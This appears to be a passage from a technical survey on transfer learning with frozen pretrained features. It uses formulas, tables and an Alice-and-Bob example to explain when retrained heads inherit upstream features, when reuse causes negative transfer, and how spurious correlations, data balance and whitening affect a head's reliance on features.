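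Traces of how a photograph was taken or saved are a better test of persistence, because they seem unrelated to its content. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen image encoders. With the best encoders, which had been trained on captioned images, the classifiers identified which of six JPEG compression levels had been used with more than 80% accuracy. When 95% of each image was masked to hide its content, the classifiers for every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

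These traces can carry information about an image's class. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, point out that photographs of different subjects tend to come from different cameras and settings. Football pictures, for instance, are often taken with long lenses. To test whether such correlations matter, they recompressed the ImageNet training images so that each class had its own typical JPEG setting, varied how often images used their class's setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. When compression was independent of class, a linear classifier could barely predict the JPEG setting from the frozen network's features. The classifier's accuracy rose as the correlation grew, and its accuracy with a network trained on ordinary ImageNet fell in between.

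A feature with no value for the upstream task can almost disappear from a full-sized network. The formula for random weights suggests one reason why JPEG traces vanish more easily than a second digit. They change each pixel only slightly, so they start with a tiny share of the network's activity. Random recompression also gives the network many examples of the same class with different traces, which trains it to ignore the traces. Similarly, Stojnić and colleagues found that applying colour shifts, blurring and greyscale conversion to images during training made networks much less sensitive to image processing and camera settings.

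## How does the overlap between the tasks limit what a new head can do?

Kleinman and colleagues found that training on a narrow task can remove almost everything irrelevant to that task from a representation. If this happened in Alice's network, Bob's head would have little to work with except the answer to Alice's task. Several groups have studied this situation, and milder versions of it, in models simple enough to solve for Bob's error as a function of how much the two tasks overlap and how many examples he has.

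### A backbone that keeps one direction

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function between them. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. Its lower layers still learn a representation, which a researcher can freeze while retraining the last layer.

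The input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero and variance one. Alice's target is $t_A \cdot x$ and Bob's is $t_B \cdot x$, where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are vectors of length one with an angle $\theta$ between them. Bob's labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between the two noise-free targets is $\cos\theta$, which is 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Alice and Bob both train with squared loss, Alice on unlimited data and Bob on $n$ examples.

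If Alice starts from very small weights, her trained backbone outputs

$$h(x) = (t_A \cdot x)\, v$$

for some fixed vector $v$. Gradient descent enlarges the weights along the one direction that reduces her loss, while everything else stays about as small as it was at the start. The representation may have 500 coordinates, but each is a fixed multiple of the same number, $a = t_A \cdot x$. Any head therefore computes $b\,a$ for some multiplier $b$, and Bob's training only chooses $b$.

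To find his error, split his target into a part along Alice's direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$t_B \cdot x = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; c ,$$

where $c$ is independent of $a$ and also has variance one. The squared error of $b\,a$, leaving out the label noise, is $(b - \cos\theta)^2 + \sin^2\theta$. Least squares gives a multiplier that averages $\cos\theta$. It varies from one training set to another, because both the label noise and the term in $c$ act as noise in a regression on $a$ alone. The variance of $b$ is $(\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta)/(n-2)$, so Bob's expected error is

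$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n - 2} .$$

The second term vanishes as $n$ grows, but the first remains however many examples Bob collects.

Bob's model relies entirely on Alice's direction at every angle between the tasks, so changing $c$ while holding $a$ fixed never changes the output. But the multiplier on $a$ is about $\cos\theta$, so it shrinks as the tasks diverge. At 90 degrees, with 250 examples and $\sigma = 0.2$, it is typically around 0.065 in absolute value. The model then outputs almost nothing, yet $a$ still accounts for 100% of the variance in its output, so a high percentage can be misleading when the output is small.

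On average, Bob's head gives $a$ weight $\cos\theta$, the same weight it has in his target, so his model doesn't rely on $a$ too much either. The error comes from the missing $c$.

A more powerful head wouldn't help, since it would also receive only $a$, and $a$ carries no information about $c$. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) proves a general result of this kind: if a frozen representation keeps only what a coarser task requires, no head can make it sufficient for a strictly finer one. A penalty on the head's weights makes matters worse. With many examples and a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, the error becomes

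$$1 - \frac{1 + 2\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}\cos^2\theta .$$

At 30 degrees, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ raises the error from 0.25 to 0.44, because it shrinks the one useful multiplier.

### The same error can hide a shortcut

Bob's error can be the same whether the tasks overlap because his labels depend on Alice's feature, as in this model, or because two separate features tend to occur together, as in Mohamud and Brink's experiments.

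In one case of their linear model, Alice's backbone keeps only $x_1$ and Bob needs the correlated feature $x_2$. If both features have variance one and correlation $\rho$, and Bob's target is $x_2$ itself, the best head outputs $\rho\,x_1$ and has an error of $1 - \rho^2$. If $\rho = \cos\theta$, the error is $\sin^2\theta$ and the head's multiplier is $\cos\theta$, the same as in the previous model.

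If an experimenter changed Alice's feature and held the rest fixed, both models' outputs would change by the same amount. In the first model, Bob's correct answer also changes by that amount, so the response is right. In the second, his correct answer depends only on $x_2$ and doesn't change. If the correlation later disappears, the second model's error rises from $1 - \rho^2$ to $1 + \rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.87$, it rises from 0.25 to 1.75, while always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

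### When reuse is worse than starting again

Negative transfer occurs when a model that reuses an earlier one does worse than a model trained without it. Tahir and colleagues compared Bob's retrained head with the same network trained from scratch on his examples.

A network trained from scratch can use every direction of the input, but it has to estimate all $d$ weights. Write $r = n/d$ for the number of examples per input dimension. If $r$ is below 1, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent from small weights finds the shortest one. In the limit of large $n$ and $d$, its expected error is

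$$(1 - r) + \frac{r\,\sigma^2}{1 - r} .$$

The first term is the part of Bob's target that his examples don't cover, and the second is label noise that the network has fitted. If $r$ is above 1, the error is $\sigma^2/(r - 1)$.

If $d = 500$, $n = 250$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, then $r = 0.5$ and training from scratch gives an error of $0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54$. Retraining only the head gives an error of about 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0.75 at 60 degrees. Bob's noise-free target has variance one, so these errors are also the fractions of that variance each model fails to explain. Compared with training from scratch, retraining only the head more than halves the error at 30 degrees and raises it by about 40% at 60 degrees. The two methods break even at about 47 degrees, or a correlation of 0.68.

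The comparison also depends on how much data Bob has:

| Bob's examples | From scratch | From scratch, tuned ridge penalty | Head only, 30° | Head only, 60° | Head only, 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 490 | about 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

At 60 degrees, with the same tasks and backbone, reuse helps with 25 examples and hurts with 250. Without label noise, training from scratch has an error of $1 - r$ and retraining the head has an error of $1 - \cos^2\theta$, so for $r < 1$ reuse hurts once $r$ exceeds $\cos^2\theta$. At 60 degrees, this threshold is 125 examples without label noise and about 132 with it.

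With 490 examples, even an unrelated backbone beats training from scratch. When $n$ is close to $d$, a network trained from scratch without a weight penalty fits the label noise with very large weights. Retraining the head avoids this because it fits only one number. Tahir and colleagues call the effect "anomalous positive transfer", and in their simulations it disappeared when they gave the network trained from scratch a tuned weight penalty. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) uses tuned ridge regression as its baseline because, when the inputs and targets favour no direction, no method without transfer has a lower average error. Compared with that baseline, a backbone at 60 degrees increases the error with 490 examples too.

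Full fine-tuning from Alice's weights gives 0.17 at 30 degrees and 0.54 at 60 degrees with 250 examples. It learns from Bob's data in the directions his examples cover and leaves Alice's weights unchanged in all other directions. The model therefore still relies on her feature in the part of the input space that his examples don't cover.

Bob's error depends on how much of his target the frozen features can express. Tahir and colleagues prove that common measures of distance between the two datasets' distributions do not reliably predict this error. For two targets $f$ and $g$ with the same inputs and noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $(f-g)^2$ divided by $2\sigma^2$. If Bob's target is the exact opposite of Alice's, the divergence is 50 at $\sigma = 0.2$, yet his head only has to set $b = -1$ and his error is practically zero. When the targets are 60 degrees apart,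 the divergence is only 12.5, but the error is 0.75.

### Does the result survive an activation function?

Linear targets, independent Gaussian inputs and unlimited upstream data are strong assumptions, and Tahir and colleagues relaxed the one about linear targets. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative values, on inputs of 100 Gaussian numbers. Bob's target was a ReLU network with 100 hidden units. Alice's target was the same network with a fraction $\mu$ of those units removed, so with a larger $\mu$ her task lacked more of what Bob needed.

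After her training, the learned representation gave almost the same similarities between inputs as the units of her target. Bob's error again could not fall below the part of his target outside the span of the frozen features, and this floor rose with $\mu$. The error from training from scratch fell roughly as $n^{-1.18}$. Setting this error equal to Bob's floor predicted where reuse would start to hurt, and the prediction improved as the number of examples grew.

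They also tried to prevent the collapse by penalising Alice's network for moving away from its random starting weights, in a case where 90% of the units were missing from her task. The fully trained backbone transferred poorly at nearly all dataset sizes, but the one trained with the best penalty avoided negative transfer. However, they chose that penalty using Bob's generalisation error, which Alice would not know when she trains.

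### What the starting weights leave for Bob

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a backbone that moves only part of the way from its random weights. In the paper's simplest model, as before, the network is linear, the inputs are Gaussian and Alice has unlimited data. But the network is extremely wide, and its starting weights don't vanish.

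Each hidden unit starts with random weights on all the inputs. Alice's training adds a change along $t_A$ and leaves the random part in place. The similarity between two inputs in the frozen representation becomes

$$h(x)\cdot h(x') \;\propto\; x \cdot x' + \chi\,(t_A\cdot x)(t_A \cdot x') .$$

The first term comes from initialisation. The second is what physicists call a spike, and its strength $\chi$ increases with how far Alice's training moves the features. For a head, this is equivalent to stretching the original inputs only along Alice's direction, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\chi}$.

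With $r$ examples per input dimension ($r < 1$), no label noise, and a head trained to convergence, Lauditi and colleagues' formula for Bob's error simplifies to

$$(1 - r)\left[\,1 - \cos^2\theta + \frac{\cos^2\theta}{(1 + \chi r)^2}\right] .$$

For $r = 0.5$, $\theta = 60°$ and $\chi = 2$, $\cos^2\theta = 0.25$ and $1 + \chi r = 2$, so the error is $0.5 \times (0.75 + 0.0625) = 0.41$. The bracket never exceeds 1, so pretraining never increases the error in this model. Without the spike, the error is $1 - r$, the same as when training from scratch.

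| Frozen representation ($r = 0.5$, no label noise) | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only ($\chi = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Starting weights and a spike of $\chi = 2$ | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Starting weights and an unlimited spike | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Alice's direction only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The last two rows differ only in whether anything remains from initialisation, and at 60 degrees, keeping some of it halves the error. So the harm here comes from losing the other directions, not from the strong upstream feature by itself.

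With fewer examples than dimensions, gradient descent again finds the shortest weight vector for the head that fits the examples. Stretching $a$ lets a smaller weight produce the same response to $a$, so the fit favors $a$. At 60 degrees, Bob's target has a weight of 0.5 on $a$ and 0.87 on the new direction $c$. With the starting weights alone, the model's average response is 0.25 to $a$ and 0.43 to $c$, half of the correct values, because his examples cover half of the dimensions. The spike of $\chi = 2$ raises the response to $a$ to 0.375 and leaves the response to $c$ at 0.43.

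Bob's model therefore improves on the part of his task that overlaps with Alice's and gets no worse on the rest. It also leans towards her feature, since the ratio of the two responses is 0.87, compared with 0.58 in the target. More data reduces this tilt, which disappears at $r = 1$.

That holds only if the head trains to convergence. With plenty of data, gradient descent corrects errors along the stretched direction $1 + \chi$ times as fast as along the others, so stopping training early makes the head depend more on Alice's feature.

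Mohamud and Brink's networks seem closer to this model than to the collapsed one, since Bob could still read many MNIST digits that were independent of Alice's.

### When Alice has too little data

Lauditi and colleagues then gave Alice a limited number of examples, $r_A$ per input dimension. Her network now also learns accidents of her sample, which they represent by a random direction $g$ unrelated to $t_A$. The clearest result is for a backbone that has collapsed to one direction. It keeps a mixture,

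$$\sqrt{r_A}\; t_A + \sqrt{1 - r_A}\; g ,$$

and if $g$ is also unrelated to Bob's target, his error is $1 - r_A\cos^2\theta$. Suppose Bob has exactly the same task as Alice and she had half as many examples as input dimensions. His error is 0.5, and no amount of downstream data reduces it. Half of the variance in his predictions comes from the accidental direction, which helps with neither task.

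If the starting weights survive, the damage is harder to predict. The representation then contains a signal term of strength $c_2$ along $t_A$, a noise term of strength $c_3$ along $g$, and a crosstalk term of strength $c_1$ that mixes the two. For a downstream task identical to the upstream one, the error is

$$(1 - r)\,\frac{(1 + c_3 r)^2 + c_1^2 r^2}{\big[(1 + c_2 r)(1 + c_3 r) - c_1^2 r^2\big]^2} .$$

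Crosstalk can make a new head worse than training from scratch. With $r = 0.5$, $c_2 = 0.5$ and $c_3 = 0$, the error rises from 0.32 without crosstalk to 0.63 with $c_1 = 1$, compared with 0.50 for training from scratch. These strengths are made up, because Lauditi and colleagues don't solve for the real ones. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive, the error can exceed that of training from scratch only when $c_1^2$ is larger than $c_2 c_3$, which means Alice's training has shrunk some direction instead of stretching it. In the approximation they use for strong feature learning, $c_1^2$ equals $c_2 c_3$, so this harm can't occur there.

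Their test on photographs used a two-layer ReLU network and the CIFAR-10 dataset. The upstream task was to separate airplanes from cars, and the downstream task was to separate airplanes from trucks. Stronger feature learning upstream reduced the downstream error when downstream examples were few. This advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, until the error was about the same for every strength of feature learning.

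### Can pretrained features be worse than random ones?

If a new head on a pretrained backbone does worse than a network trained from scratch, this means only that training could have found better features. It is more serious if the new head does worse than one on a backbone with random weights, because that means the upstream training removed something useful. In Lauditi and colleagues' model, a pretrained backbone can't do worse than a random one when upstream data is unlimited. Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, found that it can in a nonlinear model.

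They generated each input from a short list of hidden Gaussian numbers. A matrix of "generative features" turns the list into a long input vector, with negative values set to zero, and a separate labelling rule assigns the same list to one of two classes. They could make Bob's task differ from Alice's by replacing some of the features, adding noise to them, or changing the labelling rule. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on Alice's task, froze the first layer, and retrained the output layer on Bob's with cross-entropy and a small weight penalty. They predicted the resulting error using a method from statistical physics, and simulations agreed closely.

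Frozen pretrained features beat training from scratch when the new task had few examples or was strongly related to the original. Their advantage over random features shrank as the tasks' labelling rules diverged, and when the tasks were unrelated enough they did worse than random features, which Gerace and colleagues attribute to over-specialisation. Replacing or perturbing the generative features had a surprisingly similar effect to changing the labelling rule, so in this model how strongly the tasks were related mattered more than the kind of relation.

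Experiments on handwritten letters gave similar curves. Alice's task was to separate A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S. Bob's task was the same, except that F replaced E and I replaced J. The pretrained features always beat random ones. They also beat training from scratch by up to 15% when there were few examples, but training from scratch did better when there were enough.

The direction of transfer also matters. Gerace and colleagues studied transfer between a task with all the letters and an easier one with only some of them. With few downstream examples, moving from the harder task to the easier one gained about 10% over the alternatives, and the reverse gained about 5%. But a harder upstream task isn't always better. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained a network on a fifth-degree polynomial, then trained all its layers on a second-degree one along a similar direction, and found no benefit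 from pretraining. Features suited to a fifth-degree polynomial may be the wrong ones for a second-degree polynomial, whereas the full set of letters includes everything the smaller set requires.

### How much overlap is enough?

In *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer on a downstream task, with a penalty for moving the first-layer weights away from their pretrained values. As the penalty increases from zero to infinity, the method goes from training from scratch to freezing the first layer. They used squared loss and the same kind of synthetic data as Gerace and colleagues, with 800 upstream and 200 downstream examples.

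When 10% of the generative features were new in Bob's task, his error fell steadily as the penalty increased, so freezing was the best choice. When half of them were new, a frozen backbone did no better than training from scratch, and only a moderate penalty gave a slight improvement. Under these conditions, freezing must therefore stop helping somewhere between 10% and 50%, but two values aren't enough to locate the point.

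In tests on real images, the effect of penalizing Bob's first layer for moving away from Alice's varied by dataset. With handwritten letters, the error fell as the penalty increased, then levelled off when the penalty was strong. With CIFAR-10 photographs, a moderate penalty was best for a network with 500 hidden units, while a network with 1,000 did best when its first layer stayed very close to Alice's. In both datasets, Bob's task had one new class in each of the two groups, so the number of shared classes alone doesn't determine whether freezing is a good idea.

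Reusing weights from a well-trained upstream model can also increase error on the new task when the two tasks share only a weak signal, as *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) proves. Upstream training makes the weights large, and on the new task they amplify noise more than the shared signal. The proof covers inherited weights in general, so it doesn't show how often a retrained head would have this problem.

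For a simpler kind of reuse, Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, found an exact threshold. Their models have a single layer, and Bob copies some of Alice's weights and fits the rest, so there is no separate head. With squared loss, no penalty and two-class labels, copying helps only if the correlation between the true weight vectors exceeds

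$$1 - 0.285\left(\frac{1}{r - 1} - \frac{1}{r_A - 1}\right) ,$$

where $r$ and $r_A$ are again the downstream and upstream examples per input dimension, both above 1. With $r = 2$ and $r_A = 4$, the threshold is 0.81. If Bob's data increase to $r = 3$, it rises to 0.95. Once he has more examples than Alice, the threshold is above 1 and copying her weights never helps, even if their tasks are identical.

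## Which of the available features does a new head rely on?

The overlap between the two tasks can limit how low Bob's error gets, but most pretrained representations contain much more than Alice's one direction. Many heads can then fit Bob's labels about equally well while differing widely in how much they rely on her feature. In the two-coordinate example, least squares removed her feature completely, but that example assumed noiseless coordinates, unlimited data and no penalty on the weights. When these assumptions are relaxed, the new head can still rely on her feature.

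### Correlations in the head's training data

Suppose the backbone passes on Alice's feature exactly, as $h_1 = a$, and Bob's feature with some noise, as $h_2 = b + n$, where $n$ has variance 0.5. The target is $b$, and in Bob's training data $a$ and $b$ have correlation $\rho$. Least squares gives the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{0.5\,\rho}{1.5 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1 - \rho^2}{1.5 - \rho^2} .$$

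At $\rho = 0$, the head gives Alice's feature a weight of 0 and his a weight of 0.67. At $\rho = 0.9$, the weights are 0.65 and 0.28, so the head mostly relies on Alice's feature, although the representation hasn't changed. Her feature gets weight because it helps make up for the noise in his. Without that noise, her feature would get zero weight at any correlation below 1.

The head fitted at $\rho = 0.9$ has an error of 0.14 while the correlation holds. If the correlation disappears, the error rises to 0.99, about the same as always predicting zero. The head fitted to uncorrelated data has an error of 0.33 in both cases.

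Researchers call a feature like $a$ spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* how much of a network's reliance on such features comes from the head alone. One dataset they used, Waterbirds, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. In another, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men make up 1% of the training data.

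Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains a whole network on the unbalanced data in the ordinary way. It then discards the head and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over those combinations:

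| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

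The backbone was the same before and after retraining, so the whole difference comes from the head. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background helps predict the bird. The head fitted to uncorrelated data in the example above loses average accuracy for the same reason.

The original Waterbirds network had good bird features. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a similar network rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any retraining. Even a backbone trained without any birds on the wrong background had good enough features. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9% with its original head and 89.9% with a head fitted to balanced data.

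Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether specialised training gives a better backbone or only a better head. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the highest group loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After they refitted both heads on balanced data, it was 90.0% with group DRO and 91.1% with ordinary training. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets after the refit.

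The background remained easy to decode from these backbones. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a head to name the background instead of the bird, it was about 91% accurate on its worst group. A linear head could therefore decode either feature with about the same accuracy, and which one it used depended on the labels and balance of its training data.

Worst-group accuracy is indirect evidence of reliance, but Kirichenko and colleagues also tested reliance more directly by swapping image backgrounds. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted two heads to sort photographs into nine broad classes. They trained one head on the original photographs and the other on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Changing the background while keeping the object changed 12.5% of the first head's predictions and 7.6% of the second's. Training the head on random backgrounds therefore reduced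 its reliance on the background by about two fifths but didn't remove it.

### Does this carry over to a new task?

In most of these experiments, the backbone and the new head had the same task. The network was trained to recognise birds, so training favoured features for birds, and the network also learned the spurious background as a shortcut. In Bob's case, by contrast, the upstream training was meant to produce Alice's feature, and Bob's may have survived only by accident.

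Deep Feature Reweighting shows that a head can leave a strong, easily decoded feature almost unused if that feature has no predictive value in the head's training data. This should hold whatever the backbone's original task was, because the head is a logistic regression on fixed inputs. However, the backbone may not contain a good version of Bob's feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer even when the task stays the same.

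Kirichenko and colleagues tested a change of task by fitting balanced heads on an ImageNet backbone that had never trained on the target data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.7%, compared with 92.9% for a backbone trained on Waterbirds. The gap was larger on CelebA, at 73.1% compared with 88.3%. ImageNet has many bird classes but none for hair colour, which probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets. Izmailov and colleagues used a larger backbone trained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, including many of the species in Waterbirds. They got 94.0% on Waterbirds without training the backbone on it and 94.3% when they did, and concluded that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning.

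Kirichenko and colleagues' appendix describes an experiment closer to the case of Alice and Bob. They trained a network to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 using only the top half of an image. They then retrained its last layer to classify the bottom half, on data where the two halves were independent. The new head correctly classified 92.5% of digits (7 or 9), 92.1% of clothes (coat or dress) and 61.4% of photographs (car or truck).

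These accuracies limit how many predictions can change with the top digit, as Bob's accuracy did at $\beta = 0$. For the bottom digits, the limit is $2(1 - 0.925)$, or 15%, so the head relied mainly on the new task's feature, even though its backbone had trained only on the old task. For the photographs, the limit is 77%, which rules out very little.

The head's training data can also shift reliance but leave it far from the desired level. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the head on images with their textures replaced. A network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4%. Balanced data can also fail to remove a bias deliberately planted in the backbone.

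### Why retraining seemed to help without balanced data

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting the head on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when that data had the same imbalance as the training set, so for a while balance seemed unnecessary. If so, something about retraining itself would reduce reliance on spurious features, and Bob would benefit whether or not his data was balanced.

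Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of all the training images in a class tend to shrink towards their average late in training. The largest group dominates that average, so a head fitted to collapsed features could be biased against small groups. The representations of held-out images don't collapse in the same way, so gradient descent on them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which earlier theory had linked to better worst-group accuracy.

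To test the first half of this explanation, they measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\, \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse. The measure goes to zero as the features collapse. Calculating it exactly for a language model on CivilComments would have needed 425 GiB of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated it from random vectors with less than 4 MiB.

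Neither half of the explanation matched the results. After more than three times the usual number of training steps, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ wasn't approaching zero on any of the four datasets, and its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. The retrained heads hadn't reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

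Hill and colleagues then directly varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group within each class. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the backbone's data and the head's data, and kept the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For comparison, they trained whole networks in a single stage on all the data, including the part otherwise reserved for the head.

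Retraining the head significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the head's data had a higher group ratio than the backbone's, and lowered it when the head's data were less balanced. When balance and the amount of data were controlled for, worst-group accuracy with a retrained head closely followed that of a network trained in a single stage. The correlation averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.8 on MultiNLI and 0.75 on CelebA. Each coefficient compares just five ratios, and one of the CelebA coefficients was 0.35, so the relationship is much firmer for Waterbirds and CivilComments.

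This also explains the earlier gains. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from a validation set that was more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained with a form of class balancing that damages worst-group accuracy, which left a lot of room for a new head to improve it. When Hill and colleagues used no class balancing in either stage, retraining either made no clear difference or made results worse on each of the four datasets.

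Some methods improve the balance without labels for the spurious feature. For example, automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the original model gave the correct label and $\gamma$ is an adjustable constant. A model that relies on backgrounds does badly on birds outside their usual habitat, so these birds get more weight.

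Equally sized groups aren't always best, though. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and the best mixture kept the majority groups larger.

For Bob, the groups are combinations of his label and Alice's feature. In the two-digit images, his data are perfectly balanced at $\beta = 0$ and become less balanced as $\beta$ rises. With ordinary photographs, he could estimate the balance without labelling any cats or dogs, because Alice's original head predicts her feature for each of his images, as far as it still works on them.

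### Large-variance directions are cheap

Balanced data remove the benefit of relying on Alice's feature, but the size of that feature in the representation also affects how much the head relies on it. Most heads are trained with a penalty on the squared length of their weights, $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this penalty favours directions along which the representation varies a lot.

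The derivation takes only a change of units. Centre the representation and describe it by its principal directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$, along which its components are uncorrelated and have variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives $z_k = u_k \cdot h / \sqrt{\lambda_k}$. If $w_k$ is the head's weight along $u_k$, the output is

$$w \cdot h = \sum_k w_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\; z_k = \sum_k v_k z_k, \qquad v_k = w_k\sqrt{\lambda_k} .$$

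The number $v_k$ is the change in output when the representation moves by one standard deviation along direction $k$, so it measures how much the head relies on that direction. Substituting $w_k = v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ into the penalty gives

$$\tau \lVert w \rVert^2 = \tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} .$$

The same reliance therefore incurs a smaller penalty along a direction with more variance. Suppose Alice's feature appears as $h_1 = 5a$ and Bob's as $h_2 = b$, so the variances are 25 and 1. To change the output by 1 for each standard deviation of $a$, the head needs a weight of 0.2, which adds a penalty of $0.04\,\tau$. The same response to $b$ needs a weight of 1, which adds a penalty of $\tau$, 25 times as much.

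If the two features always agree in Bob's data, the fit depends only on the sum of the head's responses to them. For a given fit, the solution with the smallest penalty then has a response to $a$ that is 25 times its response to $b$. If the features sometimes disagree, there is a trade-off between the penalty and the fit. The table gives the responses to $a$ and $b$ for a target of $b$, squared loss and $\tau = 1$, with three ways of preparing the representation. Standardising rescales each coordinate to variance one. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so that the representation has the same variance in every direction.

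| Correlation of $a$ and $b$ in the head's data | Unprocessed | Standardised | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.49 | 0.05 and 0.49 | 0 and 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 and 0.28 | 0.24 and 0.40 | 0 and 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 and 0.12 | 0.31 and 0.35 | 0 and 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the unprocessed head relies on Alice's feature $a$ twice as much as on Bob's feature $b$, even though $b$ alone would predict the target perfectly. With no correlation, the penalty shrinks the head's response to $b$ but doesn't make the head respond to $a$. A large variance therefore amplifies the effect of a correlation in the head's data, but doesn't cause reliance by itself.

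Whitening removes the preference that comes from scale, which works perfectly here because the representation contains $b$ without noise. In the earlier example with a noisy $b$, a whitened head would still put weight on $a$ whenever the two were correlated. Balanced data remove the preference that comes from this correlation.

A head trained without a penalty can also favour high-variance directions. If some linear head separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent slowly turns the weights towards those of the shortest head that separates the classes with a fixed margin. Relying on high-variance directions keeps a head short, because they need smaller weights to produce the same margin. Hill and colleagues found that heads were still far from this limit after ten times the usual training, so it may matter less in practice than an explicit penalty or early stopping. Early stopping also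 favours high-variance directions, as in Lauditi and colleagues' model.

Holstege and colleagues simulated a case with almost the same variances as the worked example, about 25 for the spurious feature and 1 for the useful one. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples, and the data also had many coordinates of pure noise. An ordinary logistic regression used the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions. With more noise coordinates than examples, their formula for a whitened head gives a response of about 0.97 to the useful feature and 0.02 to the spurious one.

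They then fitted heads to real representations, without balancing the groups or using labels for the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. Standardising was about ten points worse than no preprocessing, unlike in the toy calculation, where each feature has its own coordinate. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

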